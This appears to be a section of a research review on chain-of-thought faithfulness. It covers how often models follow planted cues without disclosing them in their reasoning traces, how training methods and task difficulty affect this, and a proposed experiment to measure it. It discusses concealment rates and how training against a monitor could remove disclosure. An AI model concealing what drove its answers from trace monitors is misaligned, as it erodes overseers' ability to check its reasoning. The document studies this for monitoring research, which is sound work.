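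### Disclosure without necessity

Dhoot and colleagues next varied the computation by adding cues that required multiplying large numbers, repeating a calculation several times, solving a small logic puzzle or looking up a position in a scrambled sequence. Each type had three levels of difficulty.

Necessity varied by model as much as by task. Most models solved the logic puzzles without a trace, but gpt-oss-120b needed one, and so did Olmo 3 32B on the harder puzzles. Olmo's accuracy without a trace fell from 83% on the easiest puzzles to 28% and then 4% as difficulty increased. The models ranked differently on multiplication, where most needed a trace, GPT-5.5 needed one only some of the time (a necessity of 0.44 to 0.56), and Opus 4.8 hardly needed one (at most 0.12).

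These labels don't always describe the computation a model has to do. One multiplication cue was (381 × 350) mod 4, which depends only on the last two digits of each number. When divided by 4, 81 leaves 1 and 50 leaves 2, so the answer is 1 × 2 = 2. A model that uses this shortcut can skip the full multiplication, and longer numbers don't make the problem harder. Olmo's 4% is also well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so a systematic mistake seems more likely than a lack of depth alone.

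Silent following stayed at or below 30% for every combination of model and type of cue, including those where the model could have decoded the cue without a trace. If models wrote out only what they had to, silent following should have been common in those cases. In an earlier blog post, Dhoot calls this unneeded verbalisation "chosen" and warns that training models against a monitor could remove it.

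The 30% is hard to interpret, though, because the paper describes it as how often models followed a cue without mentioning it, while the blog post calls it a concealment rate. If it is a share of all responses, it could be low partly because models rarely followed these cues.

### Reviews that point both ways

Basu and Chakraborty changed the task more directly by writing 400 short problems of four types: reviews with one telling word, reviews with conflicting signals such as terrible acting and a beautiful story, problems that combined three separate features, and problems that chained three or four arithmetic operations. The table shows how often removing a step changed the answer.

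| Type of problem | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Claude Opus | GPT-OSS-120B | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One telling word | 8% | 3% | 18% | 100% |
| Conflicting signals | 28% | 35% | 30% | 99% |
| Three features | 7% | 11% | 35% | 66% |
| Chained arithmetic | 18% | 7% | 43% | 98% |

The first three models had mostly scored low on ordinary tasks, but conflicting signals raised their step necessity to between 28% and 35%. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that conflict makes models reason and sequential chains don't. This was true of DeepSeek and Claude, but GPT-OSS scored higher on two other task types, including arithmetic, than it did on tasks with conflicting signals.

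Mixed reviews are also hard to classify as positive or negative. If a model gives the two labels nearly equal probability, removing any sentence about the acting could change its answer, whether or not it had worked through the conflict in its trace. The low scores on arithmetic are only weak evidence against the necessity argument, because the model may be able to do three or four operations in a single pass, and the problem was in its input again when it answered.

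MiniMax's scores look unreliable. Removing any step changed its answer 100% of the time on reviews with one telling word, but 37% of the time on ordinary reviews, which should be harder. MiniMax had also scored close to zero when asked for immediate answers, so unreadable replies may have been counted as changed answers.

### The same cue in a different place

Where a cue appears can affect whether a trace discloses it, even if the wording stays the same. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies…*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) asked 15 open models for advice on matters such as a county vote on resettling refugees. Each cue revealed the user's leanings, either in a plain summary or in raw material such as emails and browsing history. The cue appeared either in the user's message or in a tool call's result, as if the model had looked it up. A trace counted as disclosing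 the cue only if it stated a decision to tailor the answer.

All 15 models disclosed the preference less often when the cue came from a tool than when it came from a user message. The share of responses that matched the preference without disclosing it was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tool results. The text of the cue was identical, so the amount of computation needed can't easily explain the difference. All 15 models also disclosed inferred preferences less often than stated ones, even though the inferred ones took more work. Gema and colleagues point out that tailoring an answer may not require a trace, in which case the necessity argument doesn't apply and disclosure depends on the model's reporting habits.

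Some of the matches may have been coincidences. Each side of an issue appeared equally often in the cues, so a model that ignored the cues when taking sides would match them about half the time. The actual rates were between 43% and 58%. The researchers excluded cases where the model had already taken a side without a cue, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If tool results influenced the models less, more of those matches would be coincidences, and there would be no influence to disclose in the trace.

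Prompting models to attribute information to its source did not reliably close the gap, which narrowed for seven models and widened for four. For the three Qwen models, the gap narrowed mainly because silent matching increased when the cue was in the user's message.

### How task and training interact

Changing the cue from simple to complex cut GPT-5.5's excess of silent following from 38 points to 5. In Olmo 3, all the training after SFT changed the concealment rate by only eight points. Because these are different measures on different models, we can't conclude that the task matters more in general, but it clearly has a large effect.

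It also depends on training, because training affects what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Suppose developers fine-tune a model on worked solutions, then train it further to make a second version, rewarding correct answers to short sums until it can do them without writing. Both versions can decode any cue with a trace, and they guess among four options when they can't decode one. The table shows how necessary the trace is.

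| Version | Cue needing a short sum | Cue needing a long calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on worked solutions | 1.00 − 0.30 = 0.70 | 1.00 − 0.25 = 0.75 |
| Then rewarded for short sums | 1.00 − 0.95 = 0.05 | 1.00 − 0.25 = 0.75 |

Training lowers necessity by 0.65 for the short sum and has no effect for the long calculation. The choice of cue hardly matters for the first version but makes a difference of 0.70 for the second. A researcher's conclusion about whether training matters would therefore depend on which task they tested. The second version may still write out short sums even though it no longer needs to.

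The model that Yu and colleagues trained to answer immediately fits this pattern, since it managed without a trace on some tasks but not on others. Boppana's group also found that, on the same MMLU questions, smaller models' answers were harder to predict early, and they describe unnecessary reasoning as an interaction between the model and the difficulty of the task. But their smaller models were all distilled from R1, while R1 was trained with reinforcement learning, so size and training varied together.

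The Olmo checkpoints could separate the effect of the task from the effect of the elicitation, but Dhoot and colleagues tested them only with the simple cue, because some of the checkpoints couldn't compute the complex ones. Nobody has yet shown whether the differences between SFT, DPO and RLVR shrink when every checkpoint needs its reasoning trace to work out the cue.

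## An experiment that could decide the question

The Olmo 3 checkpoints can't show whether elicitation matters, because the training stages came in a fixed order and each used its own data. A better experiment would produce every version from one base model. It would also use two checks from research on thinking aloud. A silent control would show whether writing a trace changes the answers, and an independent record of what affected each answer would show whether the trace is true.

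| Version | Where the trace comes from | Silent control |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted | A step-by-step instruction | An instruction to answer at once |
| Steered | A reasoning vector added while the model writes | The same vector, with an immediate answer |
| Fine-tuned | SFT on written solutions | SFT on the answers alone |
| RL-trained | RLVR with a trace | RLVR with immediate answers |
| Fine-tuned, then RL-trained | Both stages with traces | Both stages without traces |

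The last version matters because Han's group expects RLVR after SFT to weaken the connection between trace and answer, while Yu and colleagues expect RLVR to strengthen it.

Making the finished reasoning models skip their traces would take less compute than training a separate control model. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* did this with the Olmo 3 Think models by inserting an empty reasoning block, and accuracy fell by 18% on GSM8K and 32% on geometry problems. Some of that loss may come from the unfamiliar format. A control model trained without traces has been trained to answer directly, but it also has different weights, so the experiment needs both kinds of control.

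For the independent record, researchers would run each question with and without a planted cue. *CRoS* (2026) uses wrong hints on questions that the model otherwise answers correctly. The questions are open-ended, so the model is unlikely to give the hinted answer by luck. The same rules would work here, with questions that every version answers correctly without a cue.

### What to estimate

The cues should cover several levels of necessity, meaning how much a trace improves a version's accuracy at decoding them. Making a puzzle harder doesn't reliably raise necessity. For most of the models that Dhoot and colleagues tested, accuracy without a trace was roughly the same at all three difficulty levels and depended mainly on the kind of puzzle. Researchers should therefore measure necessity in every trained version, then choose some cues that all versions can decode without a trace and some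 that none can. For multiplication cues, asking for the remainder after division by 7 instead of 4 would make every digit matter.

Let $Y_m(q, \ell)$ be version $m$'s average score on question $q$ with a cue at necessity level $\ell$. The quantity to estimate is the average difference between two versions on the same $N$ questions:

$$\delta_{AB}(\ell) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q}\left[Y_A(q, \ell) - Y_B(q, \ell)\right]$$

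Researchers would calculate this separately for influence, disclosure and predictive value. If A leads B by 20 points at low necessity and by 5 at high necessity, A's lead shrinks by 15 points as the trace becomes more necessary. The task view depends on this second comparison.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing models question by question in this way. Some questions are hard for every version, and subtracting the scores removes much of that shared variation. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual confidence intervals are unreliable for small samples, even in paired comparisons, and recommends a paired Bayesian method.

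The experiment needs several training runs of each method, because runs that differ only in their random seed can give different results. Adding more questions can't make up for having only one run per method. The confidence intervals should reflect variation between runs as well as between questions.

### Confounds and remedies

Methods seldom produce equally accurate models. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) trained small base models on GSM8K by SFT and by RLVR. Llama reached 32% with SFT and 23% with RLVR, while Qwen reached 63% with SFT and 79% with RLVR. They therefore also compared the weaker version of each model with an earlier checkpoint of the stronger one that had about the same accuracy. This is a good remedy, but the earlier checkpoint has had less training, so researchers should report both comparisons.

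Accuracy may also matter more for some measures than for others. In the experiments by Yu's group, tasks with larger accuracy gains tended to have larger gains in how well an outside reader could get the answer from the trace (a correlation of 0.57). The correlation between accuracy gains and gains in the trace's influence was 0.17 and not significant.

A longer trace has more room to mention a cue. Researchers could therefore test each elicitation method twice, once at its natural length and once under a token limit shared by all methods. The first comparison shows what a user would see, while the second removes part of the effect if a method works by making the model write more. Cutting finished traces to equal length would be a mistake because it would delete whatever the model wrote last.

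**Output format.** After answering, Sullivan and Koller's untrained models went on to invent and answer new questions. The scoring program read the last answer, so Qwen initially scored 20%, although its first answer was correct in another 41% of cases. They estimate that about two thirds of Qwen's improvement under RLVR came from learning to stop. Steering can also cause format problems. Nguyen and colleagues found that it made 2–3% more traces repetitive or incoherent.

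One remedy is to train the base model in the answer format before making any of the versions. That training could affect the traces, so it should be short and identical for all versions. Researchers should report unreadable answers separately rather than count them as changed answers.

Errors by the judging model can favour one version over another. Young (2026) found in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* that the gap between judging methods varies by model. Compared with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, a keyword search backed by a panel of models gave a disclosure rate 31 points higher for one model and 9 points lower for another.

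Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, set out a standard correction. If the judge reports a disclosure rate of $\hat{p}$, recognises a share $q_1$ of real disclosures and correctly rejects a share $q_0$ of the other traces, the corrected rate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\hat{p} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Suppose the true disclosure rates are 50% for the fine-tuned version and 60% for the RL-trained one. The judge correctly classifies 90% of non-disclosures from both, but it detects 90% of the fine-tuned version's disclosures and only 60% of the RL-trained version's, which are messier. The measured rates will be 50% and 40%, which is the wrong order. Correcting both with the fine-tuned version's error rates gives 50% and 37.5%, which moves the RL-trained figure further from its true value. Correcting each with its own version's error rates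 recovers 50% and 60%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which a shared correction reversed the order of two models with high confidence. People would therefore have to label a sample of traces from every version. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, it takes about 200 labelled responses to get an interval less than 10 points wide.

An apparent effect of a method may come from its training data. Olmo's Think and Instruct models went through the same types of training with different examples. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, SFT removed 62% of the base model's variety of answers in the Think models and 38% in the Instruct models. DPO removed another 4% in the Think models and 23% in the Instruct models.

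SFT and RLVR should therefore use the same questions. SFT should also produce two models, one trained on a stronger model's solutions and one trained on the base model's own correct solutions. The second learns from much the same kind of text that RLVR rewards at the start of training. If only the first differs from the RLVR model in faithfulness, the cause is probably the stronger model's writing rather than imitation itself.

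### When two methods follow cues on different questions

Disclosure is harder to compare than influence because a trace can omit a cue's effect only if the cue had one. Suppose a model answers the same 100 questions under each of two methods, and assume for simplicity that every cued answer is due to the cue.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the cue | 40 | 10 |
| Concealed it | 20 | 8 |
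| Concealment rate (95% interval) | 50% (35–65%) | 80% (49–94%) |
| Concealed answers per 100 questions (95% interval) | 20 (13–29) | 8 (4–15) |

B has the higher concealment rate but fewer concealed answers, so it is the better choice if the goal is for a monitor to miss a cue's influence less often. The concealment rate measures how often a method hides a cue's influence once it has followed the cue, and the difference between the two rates is uncertain. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent, the 95% interval for B's rate minus A's runs from −4 to +51 points.

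Medical researchers have the same problem when patients die during a trial. In an example from *Truncation by death in the sufficient-cause framework*, a trial measures quality of life after one year, which is undefined for patients who have died. If the treatment keeps some very ill people alive, the treated survivors could have a lower average quality of life than the untreated survivors, even though the treatment harmed nobody.

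*Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) gives two ways out. One is to redefine the outcome so that it includes death, much as the count of concealed answers includes questions where the model ignored the cue. The other is to estimate the effect only among patients who would survive under either treatment:

$$\mathbb{E}(Y^1 - Y^0 \mid D^1 = D^0 = 1)$$

Here $Y^1$ and $Y^0$ are a patient's outcomes with and without treatment, and $D^1$ and $D^0$ equal 1 if the patient would survive with and without it. As *Characterizing Survivor Principal Strata Over Time* (2026) explains, doctors can't tell which patients would survive either way, because each patient receives only one treatment. With language models, researchers can ask both versions the same questions and see on which ones both follow the cue.

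Suppose A also followed the cue on all ten questions where B did, and concealed it on eight of them. Both methods then have a concealment rate of 80% on these shared questions. The 30-point gap comes entirely from the 30 questions on which only A followed the cue, because A disclosed it on 18 of them. Method B would then have prevented many cases of disclosed cue-following without making the model more likely to conceal the cue when it did follow it, as may have happened at Olmo's DPO stage.

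Comparing only the shared questions leaves ten. If the methods disagree on two of them, one in each direction, the 95% interval for the difference in concealment runs from −33 to +33 points. Narrowing it to ±10 points would take about 77 shared questions, or about 770 questions in total. A's excess of 12 concealed answers across all 100 questions has an interval of about 4 to 19. The cues in the shared questions were also strong enough to sway both versions, so the result may not apply to weaker cues.

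Whether a version follows a cue can also vary from one attempt to the next. With repeated samples, researchers could weight each question by how often both versions follow its cue:

$$\frac{\sum_q f_A(q)\, f_B(q)\,\left[c_A(q) - c_B(q)\right]}{\sum_q f_A(q)\, f_B(q)}$$

Here $f$ is a version's follow rate on the question and $c$ is its concealment rate. If A follows a cue in 80% of its samples and B in 10%, the question gets a weight of 0.08.

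### What each view predicts

| View | Cues that need no trace | Cues that need a trace | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | RL-trained versions have the most influential traces and, in the cautious version, disclose the most | They keep their lead | RLVR does no better than a prompt |
| Free trace | RLVR after SFT makes traces less influential | Little or no loss, since the reward favours using the trace | RLVR strengthens influence even where the trace isn't needed |
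| Task | The versions may differ | All versions write out the necessary steps, and differences in influence nearly vanish | Large differences in influence remain |
| Separate measures | The ranking depends on the measure | The ranking may still depend on the measure | All three measures rank the versions in the same order |

The table gives the free-trace view as Han's group defends it. Yu's group predicts the opposite. To test the two predictions, researchers should measure a trace's influence by cutting it short rather than use Han's test, which counts catching a mistake as a failure.

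Steering would test whether changing the computation requires training. If steered traces were as influential as the RL-trained version's at the same accuracy, it would be hard to argue that only training can make a model use its trace. The experiment should also steer with random vectors of the same length, to check that the direction matters.

The judge should record the steps in a trace separately from whether the trace attributes the answer to the cue, because the task view covers the steps but not the attribution. The criteria should be the same for easy and hard cues.

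If the versions barely differ, researchers should be able to say how large a difference they have ruled out. They could decide in advance that differences under five points don't matter, then check whether the whole confidence interval falls within that range.

### The closest existing studies

Sullivan and Koller come closest to running the training half of this design. They trained three base models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters separately with SFT and RLVR, using the same dataset and five random seeds for each method. They then showed other models increasing portions of each trace, without the question, and asked them to guess the answer it led to. For Llama and Gemma, the RLVR traces were harder to follow than the SFT traces, even at equal accuracy. For Qwen there was almost no difference, which Sullivan and Koller attribute to the base model's existing ability to do much of the task.

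They interpret the difference as drift away from ordinary language. But the SFT models learned from GSM8K's written solutions, which may simply make the answer apparent earlier. Even a readable trace can leave out what affected the answer. The experiment had no cues and no steered version, so it can't show whether SFT or RLVR leads to more disclosure.

Yu and colleagues included a silent control for RLVR and also tested SFT before RLVR, but they didn't plant cues either. Hase and Potts compared prompting with training on the same model and penalised false claims of influence. But their training targeted the score they were measuring, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary SFT or RLVR. Nguyen and colleagues compared steered and unsteered traces on the same questions, but they had no trained versions and took only one sample per question.

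Dhoot and colleagues varied necessity only in finished models, not across the Olmo checkpoints. To vary it across checkpoints too, the new experiment would need a base model that can decode the harder cues in its trace with only a prompt. Otherwise, a low follow rate on hard cues could just mean that a version of the model couldn't do the arithmetic.
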